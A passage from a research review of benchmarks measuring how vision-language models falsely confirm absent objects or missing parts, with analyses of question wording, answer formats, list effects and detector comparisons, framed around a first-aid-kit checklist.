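Removing an object does not show which part of the remaining scene makes a model say yes. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of co-occurrence by replacing one object with another that rarely appears in such a setting. For example, they replaced a person on skis with a bear, then asked about the skis, which were still there, the bear, and a snowboard, which was in neither picture but often appears with people. The benchmark has 757 original pictures and 1,387 edited versions.

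If the person had been prompting false confirmations of the snowboard, replacing the person with a bear should reduce them. The false confirmation rate fell from 24.8% to 14.6% for Kimi-VL-A3B and from 27.6% to 20.5% for InternVL2.5-8B. The other seven models changed by less than 3 points, including GPT-4o (9.0% to 7.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (12.6% to 12.3%). For most of these models, a single companion object explains few false confirmations. The rest of the scene stayed in place, and in ORIC the scene as a whole accounted for about half of the persistent errors. Unlike a ski slope, an inventory has many companion objects, and swapping one cannot measure their combined effect.

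The swap also made models 2 to 8 points less accurate about objects such as the skis. Xu and colleagues attribute this drop to the removal of an object that usually appears alongside these objects, but they acknowledge that editing can damage neighbouring objects, which would also lower accuracy. Their third measure, the "counterfactual object hallucination rate", ranged from 7% to 29%. Despite its name, it counts cases in which the model failed to report the bear, which on a checklist would be a false absence report.

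### Strong expectation or weak perception

A model may confirm an absent item because it strongly expects it, or because it cannot see the relevant spot well. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes with 124 generated scenes. Each scene contains one object that is out of place and is missing one that belongs there, which they removed.

To vary expectation, they kept the picture the same and put a sentence before the question. For the present object, the sentence said that the user suspected, believed or was certain that the object was absent. For the removed object, it was meant to strengthen the expectation that the object was there. To vary how well the model could see, they cropped the picture, first to the present object and its surroundings, then to the object alone. Two scores summarise the results:

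PerceptionAbility = 100 − ½ (miss rate in wide crop + miss rate in tight crop)

PriorRobust = 100 × (1 − ½ (A + B))

A is the average rate of misses for the present object over the four levels of pressure, and B is the average rate of false confirmations for the removed object. Each average is the area under a curve of error rates e₀ to e₃, which equals (e₀ + 2e₁ + 2e₂ + e₃) / 6.

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
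|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that recognizing objects and resisting expectation are different abilities, since models with similar PerceptionAbility differ greatly in PriorRobust. The conclusion is reasonable, but PerceptionAbility is an imperfect measure of recognition because it only uses objects that are present. A model that always answers yes would score 100. This may partly explain InstructBLIP-7B's high score, since its published results imply that it answered yes for about 93% of the removed objects.

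PriorRobust averages two kinds of error, missing out-of-place objects and confirming removed ones. The average hides the second, which matters most on a checklist. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.2 confirmed about 3–4% of the removed objects, Claude Opus 4.6 about 6–8% and Gemini 3 Flash about 15–19%. These are ranges because the published totals do not quite match the stated mix of questions. Gemini 3 Flash made the most false confirmations but has the best PriorRobust of the three because it rarely missed the out-of-place objects.

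DO-Bench's test of expectation also depends on what the user says, so it partly measures how readily the model agrees with the user. Its crops show only objects that are present, so it does not test whether a close view of the empty loop stops a model from confirming that the scissors are there, which would be useful to know for an inventory.

### Counting altered parts

Another way to test whether a model uses the picture is to change the number of parts on something familiar. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini a puma with five legs, a shoe with four Adidas stripes and other altered subjects, and asked them to count. All five models answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers were the ones that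 would have been correct for the unaltered versions. The average accuracy falls to 11% without the questions about optical illusions, where guessing would get about half right.

Most of the animal and logo edits added or changed a part rather than removing one. The chess pictures are closer to an inventory check. Vo and colleagues started with a chessboard in its opening position, removed or replaced one piece, and asked the models to count pieces. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were right about 9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 27%, o3 43% and o4-mini 44%. The three better models all reason before answering, so reasoning may help when a task involves going through separate items, though it made little difference on the other subjects.

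When Vo and colleagues asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models' accuracy on the altered pictures was still only 25%, so difficulty with counting does not fully explain their errors. Removing the background raised counting accuracy from 17% to 38%, which suggests that the background contributed to the wrong answers. People did much better than the models, but under time pressure their scores ranged from about 45% to 96%, so some of the pictures may have been difficult.

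*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used clearer pictures and newer models. Its 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures mostly involve small numbers, such as how many ears a rabbit has. People chose the right number for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones, while sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate on the normal pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, less than the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

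In CounterCount, models gave the usual number of parts 64–67% of the time when a part was removed from the picture, compared with 22–36% when one was added. This suggests that tests that mostly add parts may understate how often models overlook a missing one.

Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised their accuracy by only 4 points. Reasoning before answering gave a similar gain in a subset of four open models. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name did not cause the error, and recognising the parrot in the picture was apparently enough to cause it.

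### Objects with an expected part missing

MissingBench-Verified, by Guo and colleagues, uses questions that ask directly about a missing part. The version described here has 118 hand-picked photographs, each with one expected part removed, such as an aeroplane's engines. The researchers edited most of them with Nano Banana 2, an image editor, and the rest with a manual eraser tool, then discarded unnatural edits.

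Ten models wrote out their reasoning and then answered a multiple-choice question about whether the part was visible. The options were that it was clearly visible, there but hard to see, or not visible. Either of the first two answers counted as correct for an original photograph, and only the third counted as correct for an edited one.

| Model | Originals correct | Edited: clearly visible | Edited: hard to see | Edited: not visible (correct) |
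|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9% | 22.9% | 1.7% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96.6% | 27.1% | 2.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 24.6% | 16.9% | 58.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8% | 32.2% | 9.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 25.4% | 16.9% | 57.6% |
| GLM 4.6V | 94.1% | 46.6% | 0.8% | 52.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9% | 26.3% | 24.6% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1% | 29.7% | 22.0% | 48.3% |
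| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 51.7% | 0.8% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 16.1% | 39.8% | 44.1% |

The false confirmation rate is the sum of the third and fourth columns, and ranges from 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking depends heavily on whether "hard to see" counts as an error. If only "clearly visible" counted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would move from last place to first, with an error rate of 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro would be second, and Qwen 3.5 Flash would be last with 52%.

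Guo and colleagues' rule makes sense if a user would tick the item after either answer, because "hard to see" is wrong when the part has been removed. A user who instead checked by hand after every "hard to see" would catch many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors but hardly any of Qwen 3.5 Flash's. The amount of unnecessary checking would depend on how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answers "hard to see" when the part is there, and the published results for the original pictures do not separate the two kinds of "visible" answer.

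The models' written reasoning suggests how some of the errors arise. Some models wrote that a missing part was hidden or outside the frame, and others described features of a part that was not in the picture.

### Attempts to correct the answer

Guo and colleagues next gave the models a simulated report from an object detector. The report always stated that the detector had not found the part, which was correct for every edited photograph. Some models saw the report before answering. In a separate condition, they saw it after their first answer and then answered again. The table shows the share of edited photographs for which each model correctly answered "not visible".

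| Model | No report | Report before answering | Report after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.4% | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.3% | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.5% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.6% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| GLM 4.6V | 52.5% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.2% | 61.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 48.3% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
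| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 47.5% | 64.4% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 57.6% | 48.3% |

The average rose from 56% to 66% when the report came before the answer, and to 64% when it came after. Guo and colleagues interpret the second result as showing a bias towards confirming the first answer. This is consistent with the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, which gained much less when the report came after the answer, but not with those for Qwen 3.5 Plus, which gained 25 points with the report after the answer and 18 with it before.

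Even with reports from a detector that was never wrong, the models confirmed about a third of the missing parts. But they had no information showing that the detector was always right, and real detectors often miss things, so giving its report limited weight was not necessarily a mistake. Guo and colleagues also gave the report only with edited photographs, so the experiment cannot show whether a model that followed a correct report would also have followed a false report that a present part was missing.

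Three models could also crop the picture, adjust its brightness and contrast, or convert it to black and white. With these edits, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 70.3% to 75.2% and Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 47.5% to 51.7%, while Qwen 3.5 Plus's stayed at 48.3%. With 118 photographs, gains this small could be due to chance.

One failure with these tools involved an aeroplane whose horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, was missing. The model zoomed in on the right area, and the crop clearly showed that the stabiliser was not there. But the model's response wrongly attributed its absence to the crop cutting it off.

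Guo and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering:

| Reasoning effort | Not visible (correct) | Hard to see | Clearly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 8.5% | 26.3% |
| Low | 66.1% | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| Medium | 60.2% | 12.7% | 27.1% |
| High | 57.6% | 14.4% | 28.0% |
| Extra high | 57.6% | 22.0% | 20.3% |

Accuracy was 8.5 points lower at the highest reasoning setting than at the low one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 4 points with more reasoning to a loss of 21, so the results are compatible with no effect or substantial harm, but make a large benefit unlikely. Guo and colleagues take the result as support for their view that the error is deeply embedded and changes little with reasoning, but the test is too small to support that conclusion.

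Training on similar cases did not solve the problem either. NegAwareQwen-27B, which its developers had fine-tuned on pictures with more obvious omissions, got 42.5% of the edited photographs right, a lower score than any of the ten main models.

### Detectors on the same photographs

Guo and colleagues ran two open-vocabulary detectors, OWLv2 and YOLOE, on the same photographs, using each detector's default confidence threshold and a lower one at which it finds more of the parts.

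| Detector and threshold | Finds the part in originals | Correctly finds nothing in edited photographs |
|---|---|---|
| OWLv2, default | 47.4% | 83.8% |
| OWLv2, lower | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| YOLOE, default | 8.0% | 97.4% |
| YOLOE, lower | 69.5% | 54.2% |

At its default threshold, YOLOE confirmed almost none of the missing parts, but only because it found few parts of any kind. It could not find a Windows start button even with a threshold of 0.01. With a lower threshold, OWLv2 found most of the parts but also confused similar ones. When the drain holes were missing from a drinking fountain, it labelled the hole the water comes out of as a drain hole.

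OWLv2, with the best possible threshold, was right on 66% of the original and edited photographs combined. The vision-language models scored between about 71% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), so the detectors were worse overall at this task. Guo and colleagues argue that the detectors' problem is limited knowledge of unusual parts, which would be easier to fix than a strong expectation. That is possible, but their experiment did not try to fix it.

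### How far the results can be trusted

In MissingBench-Verified, every model was right about at least 93% of the originals and at most 75% of the edited photographs, a gap much too wide to be chance even without a large sample. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the test cannot reliably order the models in the middle of the table. Guo and colleagues selected the photographs by hand to show that the problem exists, so their error rates do not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use.

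Editing traces could bias the results in either direction. A leftover shadow or reflection might suggest that the part is still there, while a smooth patch might reveal the removal. BEAF's indecision rates of 5–7% show that editing changes some unrelated answers, but far too few to explain false confirmation rates of 32–85%. For *DO-Bench*, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the strength of visible traces and the number of false confirmations for any of ten models (the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.04). They found the same general pattern in a small set built from 50 real photographs.

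These checks make it unlikely that crude editing traces cause the effect, but they used other pictures and other editing software. A direct check of MissingBench-Verified would edit an equally large area next to the part and leave the part itself intact. If the model's answer changed, the editing would be the cause. Photographs of objects that really lack a part would avoid the problem.

It also matters whether people can see that the part is gone. Guo and colleagues had people verify the edits, but someone checking an edit knows what to look for. The version with 118 photographs gives no score for people answering the same three-option question. The nearest evidence is from CounterCount, where people were right about 97.5% of the altered pictures after seeing each one for a few seconds. But Alzahrani and colleagues combined the answers of 25 people by majority vote, which hides individual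 mistakes.

MissingBench-Verified includes Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 but nothing from the GPT-6 generation. CounterCount tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, which was wrong about more than half of the altered pictures. Although the task was different, this suggests that one further generation did not remove the problem. The result is weak evidence about the models that have followed.

### Are essential parts harder than loosely associated objects?

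Guo and colleagues argue that a missing essential part is a harder test than a missing object that is usually present. Bathrooms without a toothbrush are ordinary and probably appear in many training pictures, whereas an aeroplane without engines is so unusual that the picture conflicts strongly with what a model has learned from training.

Bayes' rule gives this idea some support. The odds that an item is missing equal the odds before looking multiplied by the strength of the visual evidence. Suppose that half of all bathroom photographs show no toothbrush, and that one aeroplane photograph in 10,000 shows no engines. If a blurred view is 100 times more likely when the item is missing than when it is present, the odds are 100 to 1 that the toothbrush is missing, but about 100 to 1 that the engines are present. A careful observer would therefore also make more mistakes about missing engines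 than about missing toothbrushes when the view is poor. When the view is good, the evidence should be strong enough to outweigh the expectation, as it apparently is for people.

As evidence, Guo and colleagues report that three of their models scored 76–90% on RH-Bench, an earlier hallucination benchmark, and lower on theirs. RH-Bench has different pictures and questions, so this shows only that their own test is harder. More interestingly, GPT-5.2 confirmed 42% of the missing parts in MissingBench-Verified but only about 3–4% of the removed objects in DO-Bench. But these tests also differ, because DO-Bench uses generated scenes and plain yes/no questions, and its objects may be larger than parts such as drain holes. Results from He and colleagues suggest that visual detail matters, so size alone could account for some of the difference.

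To test properly whether models confirm missing essential parts more readily than missing associated objects, researchers could make two edited versions of each photograph. One would lack an essential part, such as an aeroplane's engine, and the other would lack an associated object of similar size and visibility, such as a baggage cart beside the aeroplane. Researchers would ask models and people the same question about both versions, and check that models and people recognise each item equally well in the original. The claim would have good support if models still confirmed the missing engine more often than the missing cart and people did not.

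The answer would affect how these results apply to a checklist. In the first-aid kit, a torch without its battery cover resembles the cases in MissingBench-Verified, while a kit without scissors is closer to those in BEAF, ROHE and DO-Bench. If missing essential parts are harder to detect than missing whole objects, a user could trust an assistant's tick for the scissors somewhat more than its tick for the battery cover.

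## Experiments that change how the checklist question is asked

Researchers can also keep the picture the same and change the question. Suppose the volunteer with the first-aid kit writes, "This is the packing list for the kit in the photo. Confirm that each item is there. Answer yes or no," followed by the ten items. The volunteer has named the scissors, implied that they should be in the kit, asked about them together with nine other items, and allowed only two answers.

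Each of these features could make a model more likely to answer yes, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. None of the experiments below used photographs of a real inventory, and several used questions that only partly resemble a checklist item.

### Naming the item

Asking a model about an item means naming it, which might cause false confirmations by bringing the item to the model's attention, but this is mostly conjecture. Having the model describe the photograph and then comparing the description with the list avoids naming the item. In two experiments, however, the picture was enough to produce the error without the word. *HII-DPO* found that models mention removed objects that nobody has named, and in CounterCount, replacing "parrot" with "animal" made almost no difference.

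Naming an item in the question can also help a model identify it. *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a photograph in which GPT-4V correctly placed a whisk beside a knife when the question mentioned a whisk. When the researchers marked several objects and asked what they were, the model reported a fork. This is a single example, but it shows why having a model describe a photograph without seeing the checklist is not automatically safer.

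Which object the question names clearly matters, since models confirm far more of the plausible absent objects in POPE's adversarial questions than of the random ones. To measure the effect of naming an object at all, researchers could take the absent objects that a model confirms when asked and count how many it also mentions in a detailed description. Li, Du and colleagues did the reverse, starting from objects that the models had rejected.

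### Questions that take the item for granted

The question "Are the scissors clean?" presupposes that the kit contains scissors, while "Are there scissors in the kit?" leaves that open. Many checklists contain lines that presuppose the item is there, such as "battery cover closed" or "gauze within expiry date", and a plain yes or no to such a line is ambiguous if the item is missing.

*HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) contains 7,748 questions about real and generated images. About 3,000 of the questions rest on a false premise. One is whether a man's earring is gold or silver, although he isn't wearing one, and another is about the colour of a flag on a building that has no flag. For these questions, a model gets credit only if it points out the mistake.

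According to human raters, LLaVA-13B rejected the false premise in 2.3% of the test set's false-premise questions, GPT-4o in 68.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 80.4%. The researchers tested the last two models only on images without people, so the comparison with LLaVA is rough. GPT-4o and Gemini did worse on questions about fine visual details, scoring 58.3% and 57.3%, while LLaVA did better on them, scoring 30.6%. These models are now old, but even in 2024 the better ones often rejected a false premise.

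HaloQuest does not include a neutral version of each question, so it cannot show how much of the error came from the premise. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024) compared direct questions with indirect ones. Its benchmark, Hallucinogen, pairs COCO photographs with objects that may or may not be in them. The indirect questions ask where the object is, what surrounds it, or what would happen if someone removed it. The table shows the share of replies that correctly treated the object as present or absent.

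| Model | Is it there? | Where is it? | What surrounds it? | What if it were removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.5% | 82.2% | 59.5% | 47.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 88.2% | 65.5% | 57.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 87.3% | 81.3% | 70.4% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 84.6% | 77.6% | 64.6% | 55.6% |

Indirect questions cause much more hallucination on average, as Seth and colleagues conclude, but the size of the effect depends on the question and the model. Asking for the object's location lowered accuracy by 6–7 points for Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision and by 23 points for mPLUG-Owl2, but raised it for LLaVA-1.5. The worst results came from asking what would happen without the object, which few checklists do.

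Qwen2-VL's errors also shifted towards yes. False confirmations made up 72% of its errors on the location questions and 96% on the removal questions. If half the objects were absent, its false confirmation rates would be about 27% and 94%. The second rate probably overstates the problem, because a model that discusses a hypothetical removal has not quite said that the object is there. Seth and colleagues also used software that identified rejections by looking for words such as "no" and "not", which is a crude rule for long answers. They report generally similar results with GPT-4o as the judge.

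A further test replaced the photographs with random visual noise, so the object was always absent. LLaVA-1.5 correctly said so 69% of the time when asked where the object was, but only 10% of the time when asked about removing it. Since there was no scene to suggest the object, the wording must have caused most of that difference.

Adding an instruction to say "no" when the object was absent changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points in either direction. Asking the four models in the table to think step by step lowered accuracy on every type of indirect question, by up to 3.4 points. Neither result is strong evidence about current models, many of which are trained to reason before answering, but both are reasons not to rely on an extra sentence in the prompt.

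A better approach is to ask whether an item is present separately from what it is like. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this when using models to judge whether a generated image matches its description. For "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", the first question is whether there is a cat. If the model answers no, the software marks "Is the cat red?" as failed without asking it. A first-aid checklist could likewise ask whether the scissors are there before asking whether they are clean.

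### Implying that the item should be there

Most kits contain most of the items on their packing lists, so the list is evidence that an item is present. If the elastic loop is in shadow, "yes" may even be the best guess. But the volunteer already knows what is on the list and wants to know whether the photograph shows the item. An assistant that answers from the list repeats the volunteer's expectation as if it had seen the item.

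No experiment described here isolates this effect by presenting the same items first as a packing list and then as a neutral list of things to look for. The closest evidence comes from studies whose prompts encourage a yes answer more strongly, including DO-Bench, where the user states a belief about the object.

Jiang and colleagues varied the pressure in five steps, using the 800 generated images in their benchmark, Ghost-100 (April 2026). In six of its eight equal-sized categories, the model has to read a name or a time that is missing or unreadable. In the other two, it has to say whether an object is present when the scene or a person's posture suggests that it is, for example when a speaker stands at a podium without a microphone.

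Several of the nine open models tested made almost no false confirmations on the object images at any level of pressure, but often invented names and times. The benchmark's overall hallucination rates are therefore a poor guide to how models perform on checklists. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B's overall rate rose from 21% at the lowest pressure to 38% at the highest, but three-quarters of the images behind those figures were used for reading tasks.

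Jiang and colleagues do not give separate rates for the object images, but the overall rates sometimes put an upper limit on them. At the highest pressure, Gemma-4-E4B hallucinated on 0.12% of the 800 images, which is one image, so it made at most one false confirmation on the 200 object images. Its overall rate was 1.5% at the lowest pressure and peaked at 13.5% in the middle. These figures need some caution, because the paper also gives this model an average of 2.05% across the five levels, and a peak of 13.5% alone would add 2.7 points to that average.

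The published replies show how a stronger prompt can change an answer. In the podium scene, a model twice answered correctly that the microphone was absent. The third prompt was an instruction to scan for small, blurred or partly hidden microphones and to decide on the visual evidence. The model then wrongly answered that one was present, on the grounds that a microphone was probably built into the podium. Its stated confidence was 95 for both the correct answers and the wrong one. At the highest pressure, it again answered that the microphone was absent.

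For the object questions, the levels differ in more than tone, although Jiang and colleagues describe tone as the only change. The fourth-level prompt includes an instruction to "err on the side of PRESENT" when uncertain, and the fifth requires that answer unless the model is completely certain that the object is absent. A model that follows these new decision rules should confirm more absent objects. In signal detection terms, the rules call for a more negative c, so a rise in false confirmations partly measures obedience. The third level is a fairer test of pressure because it contains no such rule.

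Some images may also be faulty. In an automated audit, only 78% of the images in the posture category met the design requirements that the object be absent and that the scene suggest it. In one published example, a model repeatedly reported earbuds and described one in a woman's ear. Without a reliable check of that image, it is hard to know whether the model hallucinated the earbud or the image generator drew one.

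*Tone Matters* (2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, had no images in which the object was absent, so its finding that stronger prompts sometimes reduce hallucination applies to reading tasks. The evidence that pressure changes what models report is good, but the evidence that it causes many false confirmations of missing objects is weak. It is still a conjecture that a packing list has the same effect merely by implying what should be there.

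### Limiting the possible answers

A checklist that permits only yes or no gives the model no way to report that the view is unclear. A multiple-choice question has the equivalent problem when all its options are wrong. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumbleBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can reject every option. It has 22,831 questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Each has five options, the last being "None of the above".

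GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to make the wrong options plausible, wrote about 42,000 questions from detailed annotations of photographs. Annotators then deleted 45% of them and corrected another 11%. On the finished benchmark, the best of the 19 models, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, scored 73.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 72.2%.

In a harder version, the researchers removed the correct option from every question that had one, so that "None of the above" was always right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell to 28.9% and GLM-4.1V-Thinking's to 0.06%. Several models, including LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo-D, scored 0%. Random guessing would score 20–25%, depending on how many options remained, so the models at or near 0% consistently chose a wrong option over "None of the above".

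Qwen2.5-VL-7B did choose "None of the above" for 90.5% of the questions when Tong and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise. It apparently could detect that an image showed nothing, but not that a real scene lacked the things the options described. Inventory checks require detecting a missing item in a real scene, because a photograph of a kit without scissors is still full of relevant objects.

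Cambrian-8B was the exception, correctly choosing "None of the above" 60.7% of the time in the harder version. It also had the lowest score on the original benchmark (55.6%). It may choose that option more readily, which would help when every other option is wrong but hurt otherwise.

Tong and colleagues' results apply most directly to checklist lines such as "Which size of dressing is in the front pocket: small, medium or large?" If the pocket is empty, all three answers are wrong, but the wording implies that one is right. An ordinary yes/no line is less restrictive because it always allows "no", which is the correct answer for the missing scissors.

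Most of the models that Lan and colleagues tested rarely chose an "unknown" option, even without an image. None of the studies here tested the same absent objects with and without "unknown" as a third option alongside yes and no, so the idea that the two-answer format increases false confirmations is a conjecture.

### Asking about many items at once

The results of two studies seem to conflict on whether long lists make models less accurate. In the earlier study, Chen and colleagues introduced a benchmark called ROPE (Recognition-based Object Probing Evaluation). They drew boxes around five objects in a photograph and asked a model to name each one from a list of 50 classes, either all in one answer or one at a time. The model's task was to identify objects, not to judge whether they were present, so its errors were wrong names rather than false confirmations.

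The table gives accuracy on photographs outside the training portion of the source datasets. In the mixed sets, the researchers chose the five objects at random. In the other sets, every object belonged to a different class.

| Model | Mixed: together | Mixed: singly | All different: together | All different: singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 30.6% | 34.9% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| LLaVA-13B | 27.6% | 42.7% | 8.4% | 23.4% |
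| LLaVA-34B | 29.3% | 51.7% | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| MiniCPM-V | 33.0% | 25.6% | 16.6% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4V | 45.5% | 47.3% | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 63.5% | 54.5% | 53.7% |

The LLaVA models were much less accurate when they had to name five objects at once than when they named them one at a time. GPT-4o did about equally well both ways on these photographs. On photographs from the training portion, it scored more than 10 points higher when it named the objects together.

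Chen and colleagues chose photographs with four objects of one class and one of another, such as four apples and an orange. They filled in the correct names of the first four and had LLaVA models name the last. Accuracy on the fifth object fell to nearly zero, and almost all the errors repeated the name of the first four. Accuracy was 23.35% when the researchers asked about the odd object alone and 19.16% when they put it first in the list.

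The models had apparently learned to continue the pattern. The failure did not come from earlier mistakes building up, because the first four answers were correct. Position alone seems to matter less. In a separate analysis of LLaVA-13B, an object's place in the list had little effect on errors.

Arena-T2I Hard, from June 2026, reports a contrasting result. To choose a judge for generated images, Ban and colleagues took 100 user-written descriptions and generated one image from each. They split the descriptions into 1,810 yes/no questions, about 18 per image, and a person labelled the answer to each one. Three models then answered the questions all at once and one at a time.

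The two methods gave the same answer to 93.8% of the questions on average. Asking everything at once was slightly more accurate for all three models, by at most 1.7 points. This setup is closer to a checklist than ROPE is, because each question names something that should be in the image and the model answers yes or no. The judges also received the original description of what the image was supposed to show.

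The person labelled 1,268 answers as yes, 505 as no and 37 as irrelevant. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B wrongly answered yes to 15% to 19% of the questions whose correct answer was no. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 51%, although it recognised 99% of the requirements the image satisfied. This looks like a yes bias, since its overall share of yes answers was about 11 percentage points too high, while the other two models were within 2 points.

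These false-yes rates cover all kinds of requirements, including colours, counts and positions, not just missing objects. In a published example with 33 questions, all three models correctly reported that a goddess was missing from a picture of the god Vishnu. Qwen3-VL-32B's extra errors were mostly about details, such as which of his hands held a sword or a bow. The rates for whole missing objects could therefore be lower.

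The two methods can give the same answer and both be wrong. The three models got roughly 7%, 8% and 12% of the questions wrong when answering them together. When the methods give opposite answers to a yes/no question, exactly one is wrong, so a disagreement rate of about 6% accounts for only about 3 points of error in each method. Most of the errors must therefore occur with both methods, and a volunteer who asked about the items together, then singly, and checked only the differences would miss them.

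### Why the two studies differ

One likely reason is that Arena-T2I Hard used newer and stronger models. The largest losses in ROPE came from LLaVA models available in 2024, while GPT-4o lost almost nothing even then.

The questions in ROPE and Arena-T2I Hard also differ. ROPE identifies each object by a numbered box, and nothing in the text distinguishes the fifth object from the first four. If the model uses the picture poorly, its strongest clue is the name repeated for those four. In Arena-T2I Hard, every question names what to look for, which gives the model a new cue to check against the image.

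A larger study from November 2026, *Read Together, Answer Apart*, supports the explanation based on model strength. Guo, Huang and colleagues tested 22 open models on 1,597 short-answer questions about 100 detailed scenes, with up to 16 questions per scene. They compared each model's answers when a question was asked alone and when it was asked in a list.

Asking the questions together had two opposite effects. It corrected 15–30% of the answers that each model had got wrong when asked singly. It also spoiled some answers that had been right, from about 31% of them for the weakest models to about 5% for the strongest. If a is the accuracy when asking singly, r the share of errors corrected and d the share of right answers spoiled, the change in accuracy is

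(1 − a) × r − a × d

For example, a weak model with a = 40%, r = 20% and d = 30% gains 12 points and loses 12, so its score stays the same even though 24% of its answers switch between right and wrong. A stronger model with a = 60%, r = 20% and d = 5% gains 8 points and loses 3. The actual changes ranged from a loss of 12.0 points for InternVL3-8B to a gain of 6.3 for InternVL3.5-30B-A3B.

The corrections came partly from earlier questions about the same scene. From the second question onwards, the models corrected 22.3% of their errors when the earlier questions were about the same image. This fell to 15.7% when the earlier questions were arithmetic and word problems of similar length, and to 13.7% when they were about a different image. Questions about one part of a scene also helped with later questions about another part.

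Some of the harm arose while the models were writing their answers. Guo, Huang and colleagues looked at the first question in each list, which the model reads before the others but answers after reading them all. In the 14 models where the experiment was possible, asking the questions together spoiled 127 of 1,384 first answers. When the researchers blocked the model's access to the other questions while it wrote the first answer, the number fell to 61. A weaker model may therefore confuse the question it is answering with a neighbouring one, such as a question about scissors with one about tweezers.

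This study helps explain how both earlier results could be true. A list can do more harm than good with a weak model, while a strong model keeps most of the benefit with little harm. But the questions asked for short answers about visible details, not whether an item was missing, so the results do not show how a list affects the false confirmation rate.

### A no after many yeses

If the scissors are the only item missing from a kit and come last on the list, the model has to write "no" after nine correct yeses. None of these studies tested this case well. ROPE suggests that a weak model might continue the pattern, but the repeated answer in ROPE was an object name chosen from 50, so it is a conjecture that a run of yeses has the same effect.

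Arena-T2I Hard is somewhat reassuring because its models wrote long lists of mostly yes answers without losing accuracy. However, more than a quarter of the correct answers were no, so if the questions came in random order, only about 5% of the noes would follow nine yeses in a row. An average over all the questions could easily hide a problem in those few cases.

A direct test would use photographs of kits edited to remove one item. Researchers would ask about the missing item alone, then place it first, fifth and last in a list of ten. They would also repeat the test with several items missing, so that some of the earlier answers were "no". If false confirmations increased only after an unbroken run of "yes" answers, repeating "yes" would be the likely cause, and mixing in a few items known to be absent might help. If they increased with any long list, shorter lists would be better.

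## Studies of the model's internals and of decoding changes

When an assistant ticks scissors that are missing from the first-aid kit, the model may have made little use of the part of the picture showing the empty loop where they belong. It may also have mistaken the loop for scissors, or recognized that the loop was empty but still answered yes because of the other supplies. The tick looks the same in each case, but researchers who have the model's weights can examine the computation that produced it and change intermediate steps to see whether the answer changes.

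Most of this work uses small open models, above all LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### Reading a model's calculation

Most vision-language models are transformers, which pass a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token collects information from the tokens before it, and an attention weight sets how much it takes from each. The weight that token t gives to an earlier token j is

αₜⱼ = exp(sₜⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₜₖ)

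where s is a learned score for how relevant one token is to the other. The weights for each token add up to 1, so researchers can compare the share that goes to the image with the share that goes to text.

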